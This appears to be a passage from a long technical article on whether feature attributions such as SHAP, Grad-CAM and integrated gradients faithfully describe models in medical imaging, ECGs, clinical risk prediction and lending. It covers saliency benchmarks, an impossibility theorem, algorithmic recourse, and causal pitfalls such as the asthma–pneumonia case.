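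Delaunay did something similar with text, instructing the model to rate a routine note as needing immediate care if it contained an arbitrary code word, such as "velvet". Without this instruction, the model gave these notes less than a 2% chance of being urgent. The 86 test cases included some where either of two words was enough, some where both had to appear, and some with a decoy word that had no effect.

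The smallest model followed the rule only 33.7% of the time. When it did not follow the rule, an attribution that assigned no importance to the code word would have been correct, so this kind of test first has to confirm that the planted code word affects the model's output.

Cases where either word is enough are hard for attribution methods because deleting one word barely changes the probability. In Delaunay's example, a note contains two signs of an emergency. Deleting one lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, but it lowers the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence. KernelSHAP detected the relation between the two words in 89–100% of these cases when using log-odds, and in 57–82% when using probabilities.

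A method that finds "velvet" may still miss the faint cues that a network combines when it analyzes a lung image. The planted cause must also affect the model's output. Delaunay wrote the emergency notes so that the sentences with clinical signs of urgency determine the correct answer. About 49% of the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest came from these sentences, compared with 33% for a random ranking. But the model may have based its answer on something else, so the comparison measures plausibility.

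### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers have most often compared heat maps with outlines that experts drew around the disease. The best-known study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), tested seven methods on convolutional networks trained to recognise ten findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree.

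The study used two measures. Overlap is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The hit rate is the proportion of maps whose hottest point falls inside the outline. The two measures can differ widely. For example, one map counted as a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap was 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower, and it did less well on findings that were small or had complex shapes. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'. All these figures come from X-rays on which the network had correctly recognised the finding.

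Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the networks or the heat maps caused the poor scores. If a network used the marker at the edge, a faithful map would miss the outline and score poorly. One result suggests the problem lies in the maps. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly (AUC 0.969), but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network could hardly have done so well without using the devices themselves, and a coarse grid shows thin tubes poorly. But the network may also have learned that patients with tubes tend to look ill in other ways.

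For comparison, Arun and colleagues also averaged the outlines from all the training and validation images and used the result as a "map" for every new patient. This average contains no information about the patient or the network, but on the pneumonia images it matched the outlines better than the maps from seven of the eight methods. Pneumonia often appears in similar parts of the chest, so a method can do fairly well by always highlighting those parts.

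The table shows this comparison and two other tests for four of the methods. In each cell, the first answer is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions.

| Method | Better than the average outline? | Changes with random weights? | Similar in two separately trained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
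| XRAI | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Integrated gradients | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Plain gradients | No / No | No / Yes | No / No |

XRAI had the best match with the outlines and the most repeatable maps, but it failed the test with random weights on both sets of images. All three results may arise because XRAI mostly traces visible structures, and so highlights sensible regions every time, whatever the network has learned. Training must have had some effect, though, because XRAI's maps matched the outlines better when the network was trained than when its weights were random. Still, choosing a method for its plausibility and stability would have favoured XRAI over Grad-CAM, even though XRAI's maps depended less on the network.

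Low similarity between the attributions for separately trained networks is also weak evidence against a method, since two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that radiologists' outlines leave out features a network could sensibly use. For example, a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, but much of the tube lies outside the outline.

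A localisation score therefore shows how often the warm area coincides with where experts see the disease, but not whether the network used that area. Heat maps can score much better than they do on chest X-rays. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 images, with most misses on very small or faint nodules. These higher scores have the same limits as evidence of faithfulness.

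### Can a heat map expose a wrong prediction?

One practical argument for plausible heat maps is that a doctor could spot a model's error when the map highlights the wrong place. Many evaluations cannot test this because they leave out the cases the model got wrong. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, clinicians gave 100 heat maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly.

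Chapagai and colleagues included the errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches) on X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions by each network, using images from that hospital, another American hospital and two in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

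For each finding, the team calculated how concentrated the heat map was on the chest, relative to a map spread evenly over the image. For the convolutional network, this ratio was typically about 1.6 for both correct findings and false alarms. The table compares how well this ratio and the network's confidence (how far its score was above the threshold) separated correct findings from false alarms. Both are measured as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

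| Images from | Heat map concentration | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Second American hospital | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Vietnamese hospitals | 0.62 | 0.69 |

In Vietnam, the heat maps gave some information about whether the model was wrong, but less than its confidence did. When the team combined the two in a rule fitted at the training hospital, the rule detected errors in Vietnam slightly less well than confidence alone. At the training hospital, concentrated maps were a little more likely to accompany errors, but in Vietnam they were less likely to.

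Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of plausibility. A radiologist might notice problems it misses, but the study had no human readers. Still, the result makes sense for a network that mistakes one shadow in the lung for another. A faithful map would highlight the shadow and look as reasonable as the map for a correct finding.

Chapagai and colleagues also describe an exact relation between the map and the score for the type of convolutional network in the study. These networks average each feature map over the image and then compute the score as a weighted sum of the averages. The cells of the Grad-CAM map therefore add up to the score, apart from a constant, before the negative values are removed. In the earlier example with maps for haze and clear markings, the four totals were −2, 5, 0 and −2, so together they raise the score by 1. The published heat map shows only the 5. The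 full map has a form of completeness, but only for the cells of the last grid. It does not show which pixels those cells got their information from.

One way around this is to stop the network from mixing distant parts of the image. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores an X-ray patch by patch, so a marker at the edge could affect only the patch that contains it. On ten findings, its AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network.

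### Quiet segments of a heartbeat

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) offer an unusually clear standard for judging whether an attribution is plausible, because medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat reveals which condition. In myocardial ischaemia, when the heart muscle gets too little blood, doctors look mainly at the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch between the sharp R peak and the rounder T wave.

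In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used such regions to compare 13 gradient-based methods on four networks, each trained to recognise one heart condition. They added up the attributions over many heartbeats and measured what share fell in the right region. On the ischaemia network, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation put 4.6% of its positive attribution on the ST segment, compared with 38.1% for random attributions. A modified version put 63.8% there on the same network and heartbeats. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition.

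The scores are low largely because several of the methods multiply the model's gradient at each point by the height of the signal there, or do something equivalent. This puts the low ST segment at the same disadvantage as a nearly black pixel in an X-ray when the baseline is black. The modified version uses the sign of the signal instead of its height, so small deflections count as much as large ones.

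This bias can make the method look accurate on other conditions. In right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, the relevant region contains the R peak. The unmodified version that gave the ST segment almost no attribution put 97% of its attribution in that region, so a researcher who tested only this condition would have thought the method excellent.

Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They reason that 4.6% and 63.8% came from the same network, so the difference must come from the methods. They are right, but this doesn't establish that the method giving 63.8% describes the network better. The T wave can also change in ischaemia, and a network may well have learned to use it. Deciding between the two results would require testing the network itself, for example by altering the ST segment within realistic limits and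 observing whether its predictions change.

### When methods disagree about the same model

Attribution methods often disagree widely outside cardiology too. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022 and found that the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

The chest X-ray networks from 2026 show a similar pattern, and also how much it depends on the network. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly the maps from different methods concentrated on the chest:

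| Methods compared | Correlation, convolutional network | Correlation, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66–0.79 | 0.08–0.22 (both pairs with Grad-CAM) |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06–0.45 (both pairs with LIME) | 0.08–0.22 (both pairs with Grad-CAM) |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06–0.45 (both pairs with LIME) | 0.51–0.62 |

LIME's results differed from those of the other methods for the convolutional network, and Grad-CAM's differed for the transformer. A hospital that found that Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed on its convolutional network could not assume that they would still agree after it switched to a transformer.

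Two attributions with different baselines can disagree and both be faithful, just as the same lactate level can be alarming on a general ward and reassuring in intensive care. A description of a feature as "the most important" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method and its settings. But if two methods are meant to answer the same question about the same prediction and give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong.

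Attribution methods can agree because they share a bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they report what the model does. Several of the ECG methods agreed on the R peak because they all gave more weight to tall parts of the signal. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that if every method highlighted a region outside the guidelines, their comparison could not distinguish a shared bias from a shortcut in the network. Developers can also deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions.

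The choice of method can also distort the evidence less deliberately. A research team may try several methods on a tumour detector and publish the map that best matches the tumour. Even if every map is a genuine output of its method, the team has selected for plausibility, so readers will see a convincing picture whether or not the network used the tumour.

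## Whether an attribution says what would change the output

Even a faithful attribution is easy to misread. Suppose hospital software reports that a patient's blood pressure added 10 points to her risk. This is blood pressure's share of the difference between the model's output for her and its average output for other patients. She can't tell from it whether the output would rise or fall if her pressure were slightly lower, but she will probably conclude that lowering her pressure would lower her risk.

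Suppose her systolic pressure is 160 and the comparison group has ten patients. Here are two models that use no other feature:

| Systolic pressure | Comparison patients | Risk in model A (%) | Risk in model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 140 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| 160 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 180 | 1 | 26 | 16 |
| Average of the ten | | 10 | 10 |

Both models predict a 20% risk for her and an average of 10% for the group, so her blood pressure gets an attribution of +10 points in both. If her pressure fell to 140, model A would predict 12% and model B would predict 26%. Model B's curve is odd, but a model could learn something like it from hospital records if doctors treated the patients with the highest readings first.

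Switching to another complete method would not help. With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so SHAP and integrated gradients both give +10 if they use these ten patients as the baseline.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. Suppose a doctor has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a case, such as whether lowering the patient's pressure by 20 would lower her predicted risk. She answers it by applying some rule to the attributions. The rule's sensitivity is how often it answers yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it answers no when the true answer is no. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. Under four premises,

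$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing with a biased coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time does just as well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Models A and B show why no rule based on the attribution can beat guessing. Both models produce the same attribution, so any rule has to treat them alike. A rule that answers "yes" to +10 with probability *p* is right about model A with probability *p* and about model B with probability 1 − *p*.

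The premises are:

- Completeness, measured from the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity, which is the additivity condition of the Shapley value under another name. If a model adds up one-feature parts, SHAP and integrated gradients therefore take each feature's attribution from its own part.
- A baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood: some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of values that the question is about.
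- A rich enough class of models: the model could be one that behaves in one way near the case and quite differently further away. Neural networks easily meet this premise.

SHAP here means the marginal version.

The proof builds pairs of models like A and B. One can choose any behaviour near the patient and then adjust the outputs far away from her until the average gives the desired attribution. Let *v* be the output for the patient, *a* the desired attribution, *m* the amount that comparison cases inside the neighbourhood contribute to the average, and *q* the share of cases outside it. The outputs for the cases outside then need to be

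$$c = \frac{v - a - m}{q}$$

In model B, the neighbourhood runs from 140 to 180. The four comparison patients in it contribute (2 × 26 + 20 + 16)/10 = 8.8 points to the average. The other six of the ten are at 120, and the attribution is +10 only if the model gives them a risk of (20 − 10 − 8.8)/0.6 = 2%, as in the table. If it gave them a risk of about 35% instead, the attribution would be −10, even though the model's predictions between 140 and 180 would be the same.

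With many features, one can do this separately for each one-feature part, and linearity keeps the adjustments from interfering with each other. The third premise matters because the construction requires outputs that one can change without affecting the answer to the question. If only a few comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood, their outputs may have to be extreme, but a model that predicts probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

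### How often real models behave like this

The theorem describes the worst case. It proves that a rich class of models includes misleading ones, but a particular hospital's model may not be one of them.

Linear models are an exception, because their output changes at a constant rate between the baseline and the patient. The ten comparison patients have an average pressure of 134, and this patient's is 26 higher. If the model were linear, an attribution of +10 would mean about 0.38 points per unit of pressure, and lowering her pressure by 20 would take almost 8 points off her predicted risk. But even in a linear model, the sign alone doesn't show whether raising or lowering an input would reduce the predicted risk. A patient with unusually low blood oxygen may also get a positive attribution, and her predicted risk would fall if her oxygen rose.

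A model does not have to be very complicated for this to break down. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the one-feature family

$$f(x) = a x^n - x$$

and show that the attribution's sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time, under certain conditions on the numbers and with a baseline that averages zero. The simplest member makes the problem visible. With *a* = 1, *n* = 2 and a baseline of 0, the attribution is *x*² − *x*, which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. A reader would conclude that raising *x* lowers the output. Above 0.5, however, the output is rising again, so the conclusion is wrong for half of the values in this range.

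Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks, which are a better guide to practice than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, some made up of tables and some of images. The tasks were to work out from the attributions whether changing a feature would improve the output, and to detect spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. They also tested LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of a case. The theorem does not apply to these three methods because they are not complete. For a small enough change, a nonzero plain gradient gives the right direction by definition.

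Some evidence suggests that trained models behave less erratically than the theorem allows. *GradCFA* (2026) looked for small changes that would flip a neural network's prediction, using data on credit approvals, obesity and fetal health, and scored each feature by its role in those changes. Its top feature matched SHAP's in all three datasets. For obesity, that feature was weight, and when the software had to keep weight fixed, it could rarely find a change that flipped the prediction. SHAP had therefore identified a feature that mattered for changing the prediction. But this is a test of ranking, and models A and B would both pass it because blood pressure is the top feature in each.

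Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined how simple a model has to be. They start with all the models of a given kind that could have produced a particular prediction, and then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random data. Their results depend on what is known about the model in advance:

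| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Models whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| Counterfactual | All differentiable models | Models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's outputs for cases very different from the patient's. But its values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other patients using tiny leaves that contain none of those cases, so knowing the SHAP values hardly limits what the tree could output for cases that share no exact value with the patient.

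Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This is too strong for someone who only wants to divide one output among the features. If a model is a sum of one-feature trees, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, yet it still counts as uninformative when the trees can be arbitrarily deep. The conclusion is more reasonable for someone who wants to know what would happen if a value changed. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could report an explanation together with a radius within which it changes only slowly. They prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative as long as the model's slopes are limited.

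### Reasons a refused applicant cannot use

Applicants usually want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call such a change recourse. The change has to be possible and large enough to get past the pass mark, so an attribution with the correct sign is not enough to identify it.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest are ones a refused loan applicant could change to get approved. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four features for each refused applicant. They call a feature responsive if some feasible change to it alone would lead to approval. The table shows the results for logistic regression, as percentages of all refused applicants.

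| Lending data | At least one responsive feature exists | SHAP's list includes one | LIME's list includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Kaggle credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |

The first column shows the upper limit for any method. On the home equity data, for example, 36.8% of refused applicants needed to change at least two features at once, and no feasible change would have got approval for another 22.2%. Cheon and colleagues emphasise that 77.3% of SHAP's lists for refused applicants contained no responsive feature, but most of the applicants who got those lists had no responsive feature to find. Among applicants who could have been helped by a single change, SHAP's list included a responsive feature for about 55% and LIME's for about 18%.

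These are still poor results for a model whose weights have fixed signs. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's result only from 22.7% to 29.7%. A remaining feature can have a large attribution even when changing it alone would not reverse the decision, as with the refused applicant's income in the additive example.

Cheon and colleagues also describe a small model that leaves a whole group without recourse. Of 160 past borrowers, the only group that mostly repaid was people under 60 with at least 60,000 in savings, so the most accurate model approves only them, a quarter of the data. For an applicant over 60 with little in savings, the marginal Shapley values split the drop from the average approval rate of 25% to her zero equally, giving −12.5 points each to age and savings. If the lender leaves out age because she cannot change it, it will give her savings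 as the reason in its letter, even though no amount of saving would get her a loan.

More flexible models can also respond erratically to changes in a real applicant's data. The team trained a gradient boosting model on the Kaggle data. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would get her approved was a drop of at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The model would approve him at 66%, reject him at 55%, and approve him again below about 50%. Fewer than 7% of the explanations for this model named even one feature that would reliably lead to approval if changed far enough in the direction people would expect. The model was trained in the ordinary way, unlike the artificial models in the impossibility proof.

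### When similar people need opposite advice

An attribution method whose numbers always point towards a useful change cannot also be robust, so small differences between people can cause sudden jumps in their explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They showed that for any reasonable way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

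Their example is a website that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. It accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Suppose the difference has to be at least 10 in either direction, and the user can change it by at most 10. If the person is lighter than the background by 1, the user has to make the person lighter, because reversing the contrast would take a change of 11. If the person is darker by 1, the user has to make the person darker. An attribution that changed smoothly from one picture to the other would have to pass through zero, where it recommends nothing. Yet a user whose picture has no contrast could succeed by making the person either lighter or darker.

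In this case, it seems better to give up robustness, because the two users need opposite advice and a jump between their explanations reflects how the website works. As an alternative, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving several attributions at once, so that a user near the middle would see both options. The conflict does not arise for linear models, since the same direction works for everyone.

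### Asking the model directly

A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict at a pressure of 140 can enter 140 and run it. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the question is, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. Four runs, at 155, 150, 145 and 140, would distinguish model A from model B, which the attribution of +10 cannot do.

Cheon and colleagues apply this idea to recourse. Their responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

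$$\mu_j = \frac{\text{changes to feature } j \text{ that lead to approval}}{\text{all feasible changes to feature } j}$$

In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

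When a feature has too many possible values to test, the software can try a random sample. The team used 500 changes per feature. If none of the 500 leads to approval, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of all feasible changes would. The sample could still miss a narrow range that leads to approval, such as the one around 66% credit use.

The score counts every feasible change equally, so income can score high even if only an enormous increase would help. The team describes a version that weights changes by how hard they are, but somebody has to supply those weights. The score also leaves out people who need to change several features together. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because six features with ten values each have a million combinations.

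The answers are also only as realistic as the inputs. If someone enters a lower systolic pressure but leaves the diastolic pressure unchanged, the inputs may describe a patient whom no treatment could produce. The model's response to the new number does not show what a drug that lowers her pressure would do for her.

### Counterfactual explanations

Software can search for the counterfactual explanation with the smallest change, instead of testing changes one by one. In the additive example, the refused applicant scored 30 against a pass mark of 60, and she could learn that 15,000 more in income would have been enough. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that such a statement is always true of the model, because the software has run the model on the changed application and checked the result.

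The statement covers only that one changed application. The applicant with 99% credit use might be told, correctly, that reducing it to 66% would get him the loan, but if he reduced it to 55%, the model would refuse him again. Günther and colleagues distinguish a counterfactual that is provably the nearest from one that is only close. No change smaller than the nearest counterfactual would work, but practical software usually finds one that is only close, by searching from the applicant's present values until the decision changes.

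Real actions also tend to change several features at once. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that acting on the nearest counterfactual can therefore be wasteful or impossible. Suppose the refused applicant earns 10,000 more and uses it to pay off 10,000 of debt. Her score rises by 20 points for the income and 10 for the debt, which is enough for approval, so she didn't need to earn the full 15,000 more that she was advised to. But if she has to borrow 10,000 for a car to get to a job that pays 15,000 more, her score only reaches 50, and the bank refuses her again.

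Lenders can account for these side effects only if they know how the features influence one another, and they rarely do. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) found that recommendations based on a single best estimate of these influences often failed or required more of the applicant than necessary. The paper proposes recommending changes that are likely to work despite the uncertainty.

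*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that most recourse methods assume a fixed model, a world that changes only through the applicant's own actions, and applicants who report their details honestly. But paying off a debt can take years, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. An applicant who did exactly what the letter described could then be refused again, unless the bank had promised to honour its earlier advice. Retraining can also change the ranking of correlated features, as Caraker and colleagues found.

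Software can produce a counterfactual for an X-ray by generating a similar picture that the network would classify as healthy. The difference between the two pictures can serve as a heat map, but *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) notes that this map shows everything that changed, whether or not it affected the prediction. If the generator removes a shadow from the lung and also slightly alters the ribs, the map highlights both. The paper instead uses the healthy picture as the baseline for integrated gradients, which measures how the network's output responds as that picture gradually changes into the original.

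The same combination exists for tables. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a version of SHAP that uses a person's own counterfactuals as the comparison group. Moving the baseline closer weakens the third premise of the impossibility theorem. If the patient's baseline is her own record with a pressure of 140, her attribution is 20 − 12 = +8 in model A and 20 − 26 = −6 in model B, so it now distinguishes the two models. It shows what would happen if her pressure changed to 140, but still not what would happen at 150.

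A feasible change that gets an applicant approved may not make her more likely to repay the loan. Cheon and colleagues describe one person who was refused but would be approved after any feasible change to a feature recording multiple credit lines. Changing the number of credit lines might reflect something about her finances, or it might only make her application resemble those of people who repaid. If many applicants followed such advice, the feature would become a worse predictor of repayment, and the lender would have a reason to retrain its model. A lender may therefore hesitate to give applicants counterfactuals that are true of its model.

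## Whether an attribution says anything about the disease

A perfectly faithful attribution can support the claim that a model's output depends on a patient's blood pressure, but not that her blood pressure causes the disease the model predicts. A model trained on hospital records can use anything that tends to accompany the outcome, including its consequences and whatever doctors did about it. A change that lowers her predicted risk may therefore do nothing for her health, just as meeting a lender's criteria may not make a borrower more likely to repay.

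### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods learned readable if-then rules from the patient records, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

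Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and 2% of the asthmatics in the records died, compared with 12% of the others. The average risk is 11%, so in a model that uses only this feature, having asthma gets an attribution of −9 percentage points, which describes the model accurately. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and if 20% of them would die when treated at home, their death rate would rise from 2% to 20%.

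The model estimates a patient's risk of dying if doctors treat her as they have treated similar patients, but the hospital needs to know her risk if it sends her home. An insurer might want only the first estimate. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unmodified model good for insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care.

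Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew several ways to correct, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home.

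Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model adds up one curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. Each curve shows how much a patient's value adds to the log-odds of dying, relative to the average patient, so doctors can read the attributions from the curves, as with the bank's additive score. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846.

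One of the graphs showed that asthma lowered the risk. Others showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but neither fully fixes the problem. Deleting the term removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, but the prediction is still too low for asthmatics if their untreated risk is higher. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk without intensive care, which is hard to get from the records because they include few asthmatics who went without that care. If the hospital removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, the model could still link some of the lower risk to wheezing or chronic lung disease, which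 are also among the 46 features.

The model's use of asthma was fully visible, but recognising the danger took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the other curves as causal effects. For example, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that a change in how doctors treat the very old might explain the second, but they cannot rule out other variables or chance patterns in the data.

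An attribution from their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, could easily lead to bad advice. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including chemotherapy and a treatment for nausea. By the paper's figures, these six together multiply her predicted odds of returning by about 4.7. The drugs suggest that she has a cancer that is responding poorly to treatment. Stopping the nausea drug might lower her predicted risk, but it would not treat the cancer.

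### The priest's visit

Another often repeated example is a model that predicted death in intensive care partly from a priest's visit. It comes from *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* by Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020), who trained a neural network on more than 21,000 intensive-care stays. They deliberately let it use all of the nearly 5,000 kinds of event in the records, without selecting the relevant ones. With 48 hours of data, its AUC was 0.85.

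The paper mentions the priest only once, in a sentence near the end. That sentence lists his visits, the recording of instructions about resuscitation, and the assignment of consent to a relative as events "highly indicative of mortality". The paper does not report how much a visit changed the prediction. The team ranked events by the weights the network had learned for combining each hour's records. Like attention weights, these do not measure an event's effect on the output.

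Families or staff presumably call a priest because they expect the patient to die. A model that uses the visit as an input is therefore using their judgement, and its prediction may repeat what doctors already believe. An order not to resuscitate reflects the same expectation, but it also makes death more likely by ruling out a treatment.

Deasy and colleagues call such predictors tautologies and suggest that a clinician could ignore them and consider the next event on the list. But the priest's visit would still affect the predicted risk. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that the model could also become inaccurate if visiting patterns changed. If a hospital began to offer every patient a visit, the model might overestimate the risk for those who accepted.

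### Describing, predicting and explaining

*Explainable AI in healthcare*, a preprint from August 2025, generalises these problems using the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between three purposes of a statistical model. Description summarises patterns in data, prediction estimates outcomes for new patients, and explanation identifies causes, so that one can say what an intervention would change. The preprint argues that attributions are a form of description. They describe a model and, indirectly, the data it was trained on, but they cannot identify causes when the model learned only associations.

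To illustrate this, the team simulated patients with suspected kidney disease in a hospital. Because they had written the rules that generated the data, they knew every cause. They trained a gradient boosting model on 20,000 simulated patients, using four features, and explained it with SHAP. The model predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80, but three of its four features gave a misleading picture of the disease:

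| Feature | Role in the simulation | SHAP result | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease | Least important feature | The model already knows about hypertension |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk | The data include only hospital patients |
| Insulin | Has no effect | Most important feature | Diabetes causes both the prescription and the disease, but is not in the data |

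The result for age is the least intuitive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 younger people and 20 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. All 30 go to hospital, along with 10 younger and 180 older people who have different illnesses. In the hospital, 10 of the 20 younger patients (50%) have kidney disease, compared with 20 of the 200 older ones (10%). Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have kidney disease in the population but one-fifth as likely in the hospital, a reversal that statisticians call collider bias.

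A doctor who used the SHAP ranking to advise patients would start with insulin and end with smoking. Stopping insulin would do nothing for the kidneys and probably harm the patient, but never having smoked would have lowered the risk. The preprint concludes that attributions are a poor basis for advice to patients. It concludes the same about weights in models that people can read directly, because usually at most one variable, such as a treatment, meets the conditions for interpreting its weight as a causal effect.

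It also concludes that checking whether a model's attributions look right is a poor way to judge the model. A doctor might reject the kidney model because it treats old age as protective, even though that pattern is accurate for the hospital's patients and improves the predictions.

In the pneumonia case, a reason that looked wrong revealed a real danger because using the model could change patients' outcomes. A low score could send an asthmatic home and take away the care that had made her risk low. A prediction of kidney disease cannot change whether a patient already has it, so the pattern for age should hold as long as the hospital admits the same kinds of patients. A strange attribution is therefore a good reason to find out where the pattern came from and whether it would still hold once the hospital used the model.

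The simulation shows that good predictions and misleading attributions can occur together, but not how often, because the team built all three problems into the data.

### Attributions as hypotheses

Attributions can still suggest causes for researchers to investigate, and the preprint accepts this as a legitimate use. The asthma pattern, for example, was wrong about asthma, but it suggested that fast, aggressive treatment saves many pneumonia patients. Researchers could test in a trial whether other patients would benefit from the same treatment.

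Attributions can also lead to discoveries about the data. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate puzzled Caruana and colleagues because it was flat between 40 and 120. They found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. Hospitals had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero, as they did for 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

However, the size of an attribution is a poor guide to which hypothesis to test first. In the kidney simulation, a researcher who tested the features from largest attribution to smallest would start with the only one that has no effect on the disease.

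Abgrall and colleagues defend the use of predictors with no clear causal link to the outcome, because these predictors can improve accuracy and doctors routinely use drugs without fully understanding how they work. This is a reasonable defence of prediction, but it does not support another argument in their review, that explanations help doctors focus on the factors they can modify. In the simulation, for example, an insulin prescription is a factor doctors can modify, but modifying it would be a mistake.

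### Shapley values with a causal diagram

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed building causal knowledge into the attribution by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This did not move credit towards the cause in the loan example, but it can do so when the predictions for partly known cases are conditional averages.
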